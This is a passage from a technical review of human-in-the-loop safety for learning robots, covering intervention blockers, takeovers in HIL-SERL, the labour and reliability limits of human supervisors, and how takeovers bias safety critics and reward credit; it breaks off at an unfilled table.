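A loading dock has both types of danger. A supervisor with no training in robotics can see a robot rolling towards the edge. But if the robot picks up a load too heavy for its brakes and five minutes later has to go down a ramp towards the edge, nobody can stop it on the ramp. The supervisor would have had to block the pickup, even though it looked harmless.

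The environment also has to be slow enough for the person to react while the robot still has room to brake. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and the person takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the stopping distance grows by a metre. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down, which is possible with software but not with physical events such as a falling box. They note that slowing the games could make learning too slow to be practical.

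Finally, a safe substitute for the blocked action has to exist, and someone has to know what it is. Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but it may be the worst thing to do for a flying drone or a car in the fast lane. Safe substitutes were easy to find in the three games. For example, the agent can always move up in Pong or hold fire in Space Invaders, and neither action leads to another catastrophe.

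### Taking over the controls of a robot arm

In most current work on physical robots, the supervisor takes over the controls for a while and then gives them back, rather than approving individual actions. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely copied example, HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer or fitting a belt over two pulleys. Later projects still build on it. *SLOPE* (2026), for example, runs its real-world training with the HIL-SERL procedure on a public code library.

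In HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot arm while the policy sends it ten commands a second. That is too many to check one by one, so the person judges by the arm's movement and has to guess where it is heading. To step in, they move a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls motion in three dimensions, and the robot receives their commands instead of the policy's. They can keep control until the end of the attempt or hand it back after a moment, and they can step in several times in one attempt. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, instead gives the person control for as long as they hold down a button.

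Unlike a single substitute action, a takeover lets the person carry out a recovery that takes many steps. If the gripper has wedged a memory card at an angle, no single safe command fixes it, but a person can back the arm out, straighten the card and try again. Takeovers require someone who can do the task by remote control, whereas the HIRL supervisors needed no skill at the games.

Supervisors also step in for more reasons in HIL-SERL than in HIRL. Luo and colleagues describe taking over when the policy is heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, or is stuck in a poor strategy that it would take a long time to leave. In *Q-OIL* (2026), which follows the same setup, the supervisor may step in when the robot is likely to fail, is stuck, or stops making progress. A takeover in HIL-SERL could therefore mean that the person thought an action was catastrophic, as an intervention in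 HIRL does, or that the robot was being slow.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects what happens during training. Steps under human control go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half of its examples from each store. If the demonstration store holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, each step in the smaller store is drawn ten times as often, so human behaviour makes up a much larger share of the training examples than of the robot's running time.

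Neither store marks any action as dangerous. The action that made the person step in is somewhere among the ordinary steps in the seconds before the takeover. Some newer systems try to recover this information. *ReF-HIL* (2026) corrects the policy using up to ten of the steps the policy took immediately before each takeover, which amounts to a guess about where the mistake began. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the supervisor of a robot hand switches control with a foot pedal, and the system stores the pedal's position with every step. A network learns from these labels to steer the policy away from risk. This is closer to HIRL's blocker, for which the exact action the person rejected is marked, but the pedal labels only show which steps the person controlled.

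The person is not the main protection against damage in HIL-SERL either. For tasks involving contact, a low-level controller runs a thousand times a second and pulls the arm towards the target position like a damped spring. A target far from the arm would create a large force, so the controller limits the distance e between the two to at most Δ. This keeps the force below

k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f,

where k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d the damping and f the control frequency. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, the spring term can contribute no more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, whatever the policy commands. Q-OIL adds a box in space that the arm cannot leave. Such limits act faster than any person could, and they make it reasonable to let the policy experiment while the supervisor concentrates on teaching.

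The original experiments give strong evidence that takeovers help with teaching. When Luo and colleagues trained the system with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never managed to assemble a car dashboard using two arms. When they trained the same system with 20 demonstrations and takeovers, it succeeded in 100% of attempts at both tasks. Luo and colleagues also report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, but their comparison does not separate the supervisor's contribution from that of the force limits.

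In one task, a robot arm uses a whip to knock a single block out of a wooden tower. Each attempt lasts at most two seconds, so Luo and colleagues considered human corrections impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead.

HIL-SERL has done less well elsewhere. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran it on five tasks with a different arm and got an average success rate of 58%, with only 10% on the hardest task, an assembly. The supervisor controlled 47.1% of the steps during training, whereas in Luo and colleagues' experiments this share fell to zero by the end of training. Liu and colleagues were comparing HIL-SERL with their own method, which gave them little reason to tune it carefully, and their tasks differed from Luo and colleagues'. Still, a supervisor who has to control the robot for almost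 half of its training does much more than watch it and stop it when necessary.

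## The hours supervision takes and the dangers it misses

The HIRL supervisors spent 4.5 hours on each game, which was enough only because the untrained learners kept attempting dangerous actions. With other plausible inputs, Saunders and colleagues' formula for the supervisor's time gives months or years.

### The labour formula

A person who checks every proposed action spends t seconds on each observation, so the total time is t multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are harmless, and the blocker needs a certain number of dangerous ones before it can take over. If it needs N dangerous examples, and the person has to judge ρ observations on average to see one of them, the total time is

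C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, each human judgement took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and the blocker learned from 120 dangerous examples. The supervision time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Because people are slow, t can fall only so far, and Saunders and colleagues assume it cannot go below 0.1 seconds. N depends on how hard the danger is to recognise, and the danger in Pong was unusually easy to recognise. ρ depends on how the policy behaves and has no upper limit.

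### Why a careful policy costs more to watch

The Pong learner mostly stopped attempting catastrophes after about 200,000 frames, and ρ rose to around 100,000. The supervisors had finished well before then, after judging only about 20,000 frames. If they had started with a policy that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples for learning to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

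The value of 100,000 is rough. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the researchers, reproduces an earlier draft that gives a ratio of around 10,000 after learning. That would cut the 110 days to 11. With either value, the supervision time grows in proportion to how rarely the policy attempts something dangerous.

Even a careful policy needs a blocker, because it still occasionally attempts something dangerous. A robot that issues ten commands a second and tries to drive off the dock once in 100,000 commands tries it about every three hours. An engineer would still rather start with this robot than with an untrained one, but the better the robot behaves, the longer the supervisor waits for each example of a dangerous command.

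Road tests of self-driving cars show the same trend. According to Evans, Google's cars travelled 1,244 miles per human intervention in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016. He gives a total of three million miles driven in 100,000 hours, which averages 30 miles per hour. At that speed, the time between interventions rose from about 41 hours to 171, or from about one working week to four. Many of these interventions probably prevented nothing serious, so dangerous examples must have been even rarer.

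Faster learning algorithms don't necessarily help. They need less experience overall, but Saunders and colleagues point out that they may also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, which raises ρ. The researchers suggest using a learner that explores aggressively at first, or training one in simulation to seek out catastrophes. This would produce examples of catastrophes quickly, but on a real dock the supervisor would have to stop a robot that kept heading for the edge.

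### Dangers that take a long time to reach

In Pong, the danger is a few moves from the start. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the character explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee it.

Supervising 100 million frames in a year allows about 0.3 seconds per frame. At the Pong supervisors' 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years, although the figure in Evans's slides is three. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the minimum, it would take 116 days. All of these figures assume that the person works 24 hours a day.

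The estimate also depends on three other assumptions:

- The 100 million frames reflect the learning algorithms of 2017, and a learner that explored more efficiently would need fewer.
- The person judges every frame, although neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, as on the original console, the game itself takes only about 19 days to play at normal speed.
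- The blocker cannot recognise a ledge in a new room from the ledges it has already seen.

If any of these is wrong, supervision could take much less time. Saunders and colleagues conclude only that their implementation would not scale to such games. But a robot that has to work through a whole warehouse before it reaches its first ramp poses the same problem.

### Starting next to the danger

A later experiment kept supervision hours low by making dangerous examples more common. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained blockers for several simulated tasks, including a sliding puck, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged "ant" that had to avoid obstacles. Human oversight took about three hours for the puck and the arm, and about five for the ant.

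Each judgement took about 0.1 seconds because Xu and colleagues labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, so the person didn't have to work out whether a moving puck could still stop in time. At that speed, the labour formula gives about 108,000 judgements in three hours and 180,000 in five, compared with about 20,000 in Pong.

Xu and colleagues also reduced ρ by sometimes starting the agent near an obstacle and by hiding the collision penalty so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid obstacles while the person was still collecting examples.

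On a real dock, the first method has the same drawback as the changed starting positions in Space Invaders, and the second would mean preventing the robot from learning that the edge is bad. The supervisor could also no longer make quick judgements, because a label at the moment of contact comes too late to prevent a fall, and predicting where the robot is going takes longer. The shortcut is reasonable where contact does little damage, or where a painted line can stand in for the edge. Xu and colleagues also suggest using old logs that contain catastrophes, but a well-run dock has few such logs.

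The number of labels a blocker needs also depends on which policy collects the data. In the grid world with water, Prakash and colleagues trained blockers on 500 to 2,000 human-labelled steps. The blocker classified 89% of test actions correctly after training on 1,000 steps from the planning controller, compared with 86% after 2,000 steps from the ordinary learner. Choosing the better policy to collect data therefore saved more than half of the labelling.

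The same results show why counting missed dangers is a poor way to decide when the person can leave. After 750 steps from the ordinary learner, the blocker caught every dangerous action in the test, but only 52% of the actions it blocked were dangerous. Given its overall accuracy of 55%, this implies that it blocked nearly nine in ten safe actions, which would leave a robot hardly able to move.

### The separate cost of showing that a system is safe

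The labour formula covers the examples needed to train a blocker. Showing that the blocker and the policy together are safe enough takes additional hours, usually more than those examples take.

Suppose each frame has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n frames in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

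(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three* in statistics, showing with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 frames takes 300,000 frames without a violation. Checking them at 0.8 seconds each takes about 67 hours, fifteen times as long as collecting the labels for the Pong blocker. If a single violation occurs during the test, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of frames checked, and the test needs about 470,000 frames.

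One violation in 100,000 frames is still a weak standard for a real robot, since at ten steps a second it allows a violation about every three hours. Showing that a robot violates its constraints less than once per year of operation would require three years of operation without a violation.

Checking takes much less human time if a program can detect violations, as it can in Pong. Evans reports in his slides that the blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of catastrophes per frame. A person checking those frames at 0.8 seconds each would have needed about three months of nonstop work.

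The rule holds only if the trials are independent, and in robot data they often aren't. Three hundred runs that start from the same spot on a dry floor provide little evidence about a wet floor, no matter how many frames they contain. The bound also applies only to the policy the engineers tested.

The bound also assumes that the supervisor notices every violation. If they miss a fraction m of violations, the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). If they miss a quarter, the 300,000 frames become 400,000 and the 67 hours become 89. A supervisor would notice a robot falling off a dock but could easily overlook one that passes too close to a worker.

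### If the supervisor misses one danger in a hundred

In the Pong experiment, the learner attempted something dangerous in one observation out of 166, or about 6,000 times per million observations. A supervisor who catches 99% of these attempts still lets through about 60 violations per million observations, which is too many if even one is unacceptable.

Some of these errors also end up in the blocker's training data. When the supervisor allows a dangerous action and nothing visibly bad happens, the system stores it as safe. A supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangers must encounter 160 to label 120 correctly, and the other 40 may teach the blocker to allow dangerous actions.

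The number of violations per million observations is 1,000,000 × m/ρ, so a more careful policy reduces violations even though each label then takes more supervision time. If one observation in 100,000 contains a dangerous attempt, a million observations contain ten. A supervisor who missed all ten would still let through fewer violations than the 99% reliable supervisor of the reckless learner. But the benefit is smaller than the formula predicts with a fixed m, because people miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

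### How people respond to rare dangers

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) measured this by showing licensed drivers dashboard camera clips that lasted a third of a second. The drivers reported whether each clip contained a hazard that would require a response, such as a braking car or a pedestrian in the road. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct. Half of the clips contained a hazard in one session, and 4% did in the other.

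The 16 participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Another 32 participants, tested at still lower hazard rates, missed 36.6% when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 56.9% when one in a hundred did. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only five hazards per person, but the increase is clear.

When hazards became rare, participants' *sensitivity*, or how well they distinguished hazards from harmless scenes, stayed about the same. But their *criterion* rose, meaning they required more evidence before reporting a hazard. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while misses increased.

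If the problem is the criterion, telling people to be less reluctant should help. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the participants in the lower-rate experiment about the effect and instructed them to look out for rare hazards. This made no significant difference, although a modest benefit would be hard to detect with 16 people per group.

People also miss very obvious dangers more often when hazards are rare, though the effect is smaller. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. With feedback after every clip, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. The gap was 12 percentage points for these hazards, compared with 32 for the least dangerous quarter. When participants could correct their answers,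 the gap for the most dangerous hazards fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the misses may therefore have been wrong key presses, which would be just as harmful if the key were a stop button.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of this research, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as searching X-rays and luggage. It finds that when targets are rare, searchers shift strongly towards answering "absent", but their sensitivity does not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

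Most of those studies used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. The Pong supervisors already faced a rate of 0.6%, and a careful policy would lower it to 0.001%. The best evidence at such low rates comes from a phone game in which players search luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of trials from the game and reports that players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

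It is unclear how much of this applies to someone watching a robot, because the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after each trial whether they were right. Without such feedback, the drivers in Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiment missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but Song and Wolfe reanalyzed the same data and found a small effect.

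Supervisors get feedback mainly about their misses, because a fall shows that they were wrong to let the robot continue, but after stopping it they don't learn whether it would have fallen. The closest experiment to this situation is probably one in which Kosovicheva and colleagues told participants only about the hazards they had missed. Those participants missed 25.6% of rare hazards and 16.1% of common ones. If a supervisor missed a quarter of the dangers in the Pong example, there would be about 1,500 violations per million observations instead of 60.

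This is probably too pessimistic for a supervisor of a slow robot, who can watch it approach the edge for several seconds, whereas the drivers saw an unfamiliar road for only a third of a second. It may be too optimistic in another way, because each of the drivers' sessions lasted only about half an hour and they knew that someone was testing them.

### Long watches and late reactions

Attention also declines over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists causes that include long periods on a task, too little stimulation and a low rate of critical events. A supervisor who watches a careful policy for eight hours experiences all three. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe the same problem in partly automated cars, where the driver has very little to do but must be ready to respond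 if the system fails.

One experiment simulated a guard watching several surveillance cameras. When only two threats appeared in two hours, participants failed to detect them correctly about 45% of the time, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a news report on the study. This setting resembles robot supervision more than the short driving clips do. But the figure combines the effects of rare threats and a long watch, so it does not show how much attention declined over the two hours.

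A supervisor who notices the danger still has to act in time. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* puts the time a driver has to perceive, understand and respond to a hazard at 1.5 to 2 seconds. In earlier work with the same kind of video, people needed only 0.23 seconds of footage on average to detect hazards with 80% accuracy. Most of the delay must therefore come after the first glimpse, while the person decides what to do and does it.

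People appear to respond more slowly when they are unsure whether anything will happen. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compares two experiments in which a sound warned people at the moment a road hazard appeared. The average response time was 0.28 seconds when every video contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The experiments also differed in other ways, so uncertainty may not explain the whole difference.

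At 2 metres per second, the slower response adds 3.3 metres to the robot's 2-metre braking distance, so the supervisor has to see the problem while the robot is still more than 5 metres from the edge. The supervisor may need even more distance, because those participants had a warning sound and did not have to take over a moving machine. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* notes that drivers in studies of automated cars have been slow to respond when asked to resume control.

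Supervisors can compensate by blocking actions well before they become dangerous, as Evans suggests. This leaves a margin for human error and may also make the danger easier for a blocker to learn. On the dock, it could mean stopping the robot 6 metres from the edge, which would cause many unnecessary stops and leave no recordings from the last few metres.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation of the crash in 2019.

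The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The driver had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. At roughly 40 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 18 metres in that second. An attentive driver would have had much longer to respond.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

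Looking at a phone is a choice, so the crash is not a pure case of declining attention. But *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes turning to other tasks as a likely consequence of that decline. One crash cannot show how often safety drivers fail, but it does show that when a plan's main safeguard is a human supervisor, that safeguard can be missing for most of a journey without anyone noticing, as long as the machine makes no serious mistake.

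## How intervention changes the dataset

Effective supervision protects the robot but leaves fewer violations in the dataset for a risk critic to learn from. Recovery RL deliberately steered robots into obstacles to collect such examples. Takeovers also mix human and machine actions in one recording, so a learner can easily attribute a person's action to the machine.

### A corridor with a drop at the end

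Suppose a corridor has positions numbered 0 to 10, with a drop at position 10. The robot's policy drives forward one position per step, and a person always takes over at position 8 and steers the robot back. After a thousand runs, the dataset contains thousands of visits to positions 0 to 8 and none to 9 or 10, and the recorded cost is zero at every step.

A risk critic therefore has nothing to learn from and can rate even "forward" at position 8 as safe. Another thousand supervised runs would not change this, because they would also end at position 8.

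A pessimistic algorithm might still keep the robot away from the drop, but only because nobody recorded "forward" at position 8.

The obvious fix is to label each takeover as a violation, so that the cost at position 8 becomes 1. This gives the critic a nonzero cost to learn from, but the critic learns where the person steps in, which is two positions before the drop. HIRL's blocker similarly learns from the person's decisions and needs no actual catastrophe.

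The critic's discount makes the robot stop even earlier. With Recovery RL's discount of 0.8 and threshold of 0.3, and a policy that always drives forward, the recovery policy takes control five steps before the recorded cost, at position 3. If the cost were recorded at the real drop, it would take control at position 5.

The lost space may not matter in an empty corridor, but on a loading dock it could include the places where the trucks park. The label also depends on who was on duty, because a nervous supervisor might take over at position 6 and a relaxed one at 9. A critic trained on data from both would learn some average of their habits.

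### A benchmark with plenty of violations

Researchers usually test offline safety methods on data collected without a supervisor intervening. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) released DSRL, a collection of 38 such datasets with more than 75,000 simulated runs. The tasks include reaching goals among obstacles, walking under a speed limit and driving in traffic.

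They produced the data by training several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task, raising or lowering the permitted cost during training. They kept the policies fairly random so that behaviour would stay varied. They then merged the runs and removed many of those with nearly the same reward and cost as others. By design, the dataset ranges from safe runs with low reward to unsafe runs with high reward.

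The share of unsafe runs in DSRL depends on the cost limit, and the researchers tested each method at three limits per task. Violations are clearly common. A policy trained to imitate all of the data had an average cost of 2 to 3.5 times the limit, depending on the simulator, although some of that excess may come from imperfect imitation.

Data collected under a good supervisor would contain few or no violations, and in many runs the supervisor would step in to bring the agent back to safety. DSRL includes filters that simulate imperfect data collection, for example by removing high-reward runs from the lower or upper half of the cost range. But these filters drop whole runs, so they don't reproduce the changes a supervisor makes partway through a run or the actions the supervisor adds.

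So a method's score on DSRL is probably a poor predictor of how it would do on supervised data. An experiment that deleted the violations provides direct evidence for this.

### Learning from safe data and a written rule

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem as the corridor example. When someone stops a robot just before a collision, the last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

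Researchers removed all the unsafe data from 17 of the DSRL tasks and trained existing methods on the remaining data. They counted a policy as safe if it averaged no more than ten unsafe steps per run. FISOR, a method designed for strict constraints, met this standard on none of the 17 tasks and averaged 107 unsafe steps per run. Plain imitation of the safe data also failed on every task, averaging 44 unsafe steps per run.

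Putting back a random tenth of the unsafe data did not solve the problem for FISOR, which still averaged about 69 unsafe steps.

Their method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with predicted ones. It needs a plain-language description of the constraint, such as "within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe", and works in three stages.

First, a large language model turns the description into a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. The researchers instruct the model to make the program somewhat stricter than the rule. They then test the program on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps and on the safe data. It should flag all of the unsafe steps and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the program fails either test, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.

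In a task where a robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars, the first program flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second, which increased the margin around the hazards from 0.3 to 0.6 metres and also widened the margin around the pillars, flagged 40%. The third used a hazard margin of 0.45 metres.

The 100 unsafe steps can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the written rule. For a walking robot with a speed limit of about 2.34, a program with a 5% safety margin caught only 98 of the 100. The recordings give the speed at the end of each step, so the robot could exceed the limit during a step and slow down before its speed was recorded. The language model eventually widened the margin to 15%.

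In the second stage, PROCO trains several neural networks on the safe data to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then uses these networks to predict futures from recorded states, adding noise to the policy's actions, and keeps the futures that the program labels unsafe.

The third stage trains a critic on these predictions together with the recorded data. Xue and colleagues define h(s) as positive if state s is unsafe and negative or zero if it is safe. The critic estimates

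V(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(sₜ),

which is the worst moment of the best possible future from s. A positive value means that no policy can avoid a violation, so s is a dead end. When the networks disagree about the next state, the critic uses the worst prediction.

In the corridor, PROCO would start at position 8, try "forward" and predict position 9. It predicts only one step ahead in the main experiments, so it would never reach the drop at 10. The program therefore has to be stricter than the rule. If the program also labels position 9 as unsafe, one step is enough to mark "forward" at position 8 as dangerous, while "back" stays safe.

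Adding PROCO to FISOR cut the average from 107 unsafe steps per run to 6, and 15 of the 17 tasks met the standard. With two other base methods, the average fell by 79% and 86%. (The paper's headline figure of "over 400%" seems to express the fall as a percentage of the ten-step limit.)

Six unsafe steps per run is still far too many where a violation would be catastrophic. Average reward also fell sharply as safety improved, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the dataset and 1 is the highest. On four of the 15 tasks that met the standard, the average reward was 0.02 or less, so the robot may have been safe on those tasks largely because it did almost nothing useful.

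PROCO depends on predictions that have to extend beyond the recorded data. When Xue and colleagues had it predict five steps ahead instead of one, the average number of unsafe steps rose from 6 to 44. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn. In one of them, the average rose from about 10 to 133. Predicting further ahead did little harm in the speed-limit tasks, where the predictions are more accurate. Removing the prediction networks altogether gave an average of 13, which was still lower than with five-step predictions.

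The paper proves that adding PROCO cannot make a method less safe by lowering its estimates of danger, however inaccurate the predictions are. But the proof applies to the estimates for recorded states and does not limit the number of violations. If the floor starts to slope at position 8, networks trained on the flat part may predict that the robot can stop when it can't.

PROCO also requires that the program can compute the danger from the recorded measurements. It does not work on camera images, and it would not help with a danger that nobody had described. Its safe data came from deleting violations, which makes for an easier test than real supervision. Deletion can leave recordings right up to the boundary, such as visits to position 9, whereas a supervisor who takes over at position 8 prevents those visits too. The experiments did not test PROCO on data from actual human takeovers.

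### What a takeover means, and how good it is

Labelling takeovers as dangerous assumes that the person took over because of a danger. *Q-OIL* includes a study of when people take over. Eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with the HIL-SERL procedure. They controlled about 40,000 of the about 200,000 recorded steps.

To judge the robot's actions, the researchers separately trained a policy to a high standard on each task and used its value function as a reference. By this measure, the robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. But takeovers followed periods in which the robot had made little progress or had moved further from success, and people appeared to be reacting to this lack of progress.

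In held-out test data, a simple rule based on recent progress predicted 61% of the takeovers, and a rule based on the quality of the latest action predicted 45%. Only about 17% of the progress rule's takeover predictions were correct, compared with about 11% for the action-quality rule.

The instructions may explain part of this result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. The simulation also couldn't hurt anyone, and people watching a heavy robot near an edge would surely take over for other reasons as well. Even so, a safety critic trained on takeovers like these would learn to treat hesitation as danger. On the dock, it might mark a robot that had stopped to wait for a worker as close to falling.

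The corrections were often poor. The human action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% of corrections for the least successful participant and 69.9% for the most successful. Of the stretches under human control, 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% ended further from success than they began.

The study also estimated how much longer the task would take after a given action than after the best one. The average ratio was 3.2 for corrections, compared with 1.9 for ordinary demonstrations. Some of the gap may arise because someone who takes over has to start from whatever awkward position the arm is in, while demonstrations start from a normal one. The ratio is also sensitive near the end of a task, since two wasted steps triple the remaining time when success is one step away.

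These scores probably make the participants look worse than they were. The reference policy had its own way of doing each task, and a person who grasped an object from the other side might lose points even if the plan would have worked. The value function may also be unreliable in situations the reference policy rarely visited. But the participants had only a SpaceMouse and two camera views, roughly what a remote supervisor of a real robot would have, so it seems unwise to assume that real corrections are close to ideal.

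How much this matters depends on how the learner uses the corrections. In another simulation with artificial supervisors, methods that imitate corrections were competitive when the supervisor always succeeded, but fell behind as the supervisor got worse. An offline learner that treats every human step as an example of good behaviour has the same weakness.

### Success after a mistake

Takeovers also distort the reward. Suppose a robot wedges a memory card at an angle. A person takes over, frees the card and inserts it 30 steps later, and the run receives a reward of 1 for success. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recorded return for the action that wedged the card is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. If the robot would have succeeded on its own only one time in five, the expected return for that action without the takeover would have been at most 0.2.

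The recorded behaviour policy is a combination of the robot and the person, and the return measures how well the two do together. If the person is gone after training, the estimated return is too high, mainly for actions that led to a rescue, which are the actions the new policy most needs to avoid.

Some of the credit may be deserved. If the new policy learns to carry out the person's recovery reliably, wedging the card wastes only a little time, and 0.74 is close to correct. The problem is worst when the recovery is hard to learn, which is likely in the situations where the robot needed help.

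One remedy borrows an idea from medical statistics. When a patient leaves a study early, researchers call the outcome *censored* because they know how the patient was doing until then but not what happened next. A takeover similarly censors the robot's run. To train an intervention-censored critic, researchers therefore cut the recording at the takeover and pass no later reward back across the cut. The human part can still serve as a separate run that starts with a wedged card and ends in success.

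The designer then has to decide what value to assign to the end of the robot's part. A value of zero treats every takeover as a failure, which is too harsh if the robot was merely slow and would have managed by itself. A learned estimate of how the robot would have done is better in principle, but the data contain few examples of the robot continuing from such positions, because supervisors stepped in.

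A harsher method, RLIF, gives a negative reward to the steps before a takeover. In *Q-OIL*'s comparison, which used four human participants, neither RLIF nor the HIL-SERL procedure learned the tasks in the allotted 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The test was short and *Q-OIL* proposes a competing method, so the result is only weak evidence against penalising takeovers.

Zeyi Liu and colleagues try to find the mistake and reduce the credit for that part only, instead of cutting the whole recording. Their method, PACT, first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. It assumes a demonstration progresses evenly, so the halfway point in time counts as 50% complete. In a later run with a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where the estimated progress starts to drop. It treats the steps from that point until progress recovers or the takeover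 begins as the probable mistake.

PACT then compares two values at the moment of the takeover: the critic's estimate for the action the policy would have chosen, and its estimate for the person's action. The person's choice implies that theirs was better. If the critic ranks them the other way round, the difference is

A = max(Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_human), 0),

and PACT subtracts A from the training targets of the suspect steps. The full amount applies to the last of them, and less to the earlier ones, which are less likely to have caused the problem. For example, if the critic gives 0.7 to the policy's action and 0.5 to the person's, the last suspect step loses 0.2. A separate term also pulls the policy directly towards the person's action and away from its own.

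PACT succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on the five real-arm tasks where HIL-SERL had averaged 58%. Its success rate on the assembly task was 62.5%. The person controlled about a third of the steps, compared with almost half under HIL-SERL, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. These gains come from the whole method, including the term that pulls the policy towards the corrections.

PACT subtracts nothing once the critic ranks the person's action above the policy's, because A is then zero, even if the steps that caused the takeover are still overvalued. PACT also relies on the person being right. If the figures from the eight-person study are typical, the human action is no better than the robot's in 30% to 48% of corrections, so PACT would sometimes lower the value of steps that were fine. Its success on real tasks suggests it can tolerate a fair number of such errors, at least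 with the supervisors in that experiment.

*Q-OIL*'s learning method shows another way credit can reach the wrong steps. It gives the robot a bonus for each step under human control, to encourage it to explore the places where people steered it. With a single critic, the bonus would pass back to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get stuck because a human takeover earns the bonus.

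Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. A task critic learns from the task's reward alone. An optimistic critic adds the bonus b for a step under human control, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

target = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The bonus therefore counts once and is not passed back to earlier steps. In simulated tasks, the two-critic version performed steadily as the bonus increased from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse. Separating the critics does not solve the problem of the wedged card, however, because the task critic still learns from the reward for the completed task and can pass that reward back to the robot's mistake.

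### One label for a whole run

Labelling individual steps is slow. The Pong supervisors averaged 0.8 seconds per step, and at that rate a 300-step run would take four minutes to label. Someone who watches the run as a 30-second video and labels it once as safe or unsafe needs an eighth of that time, and can do it after the robot has stopped.

The simplest use of such labels is to discard the unsafe runs and imitate the rest. Zuxin Liu and colleagues included this method in their tests on DSRL and calculated the labels from the recorded costs. The cost limit is 1, and rewards use a scale similar to the one above.

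| Simulator | Cost, all runs | Cost, safe runs only | Reward, all runs | Reward, safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
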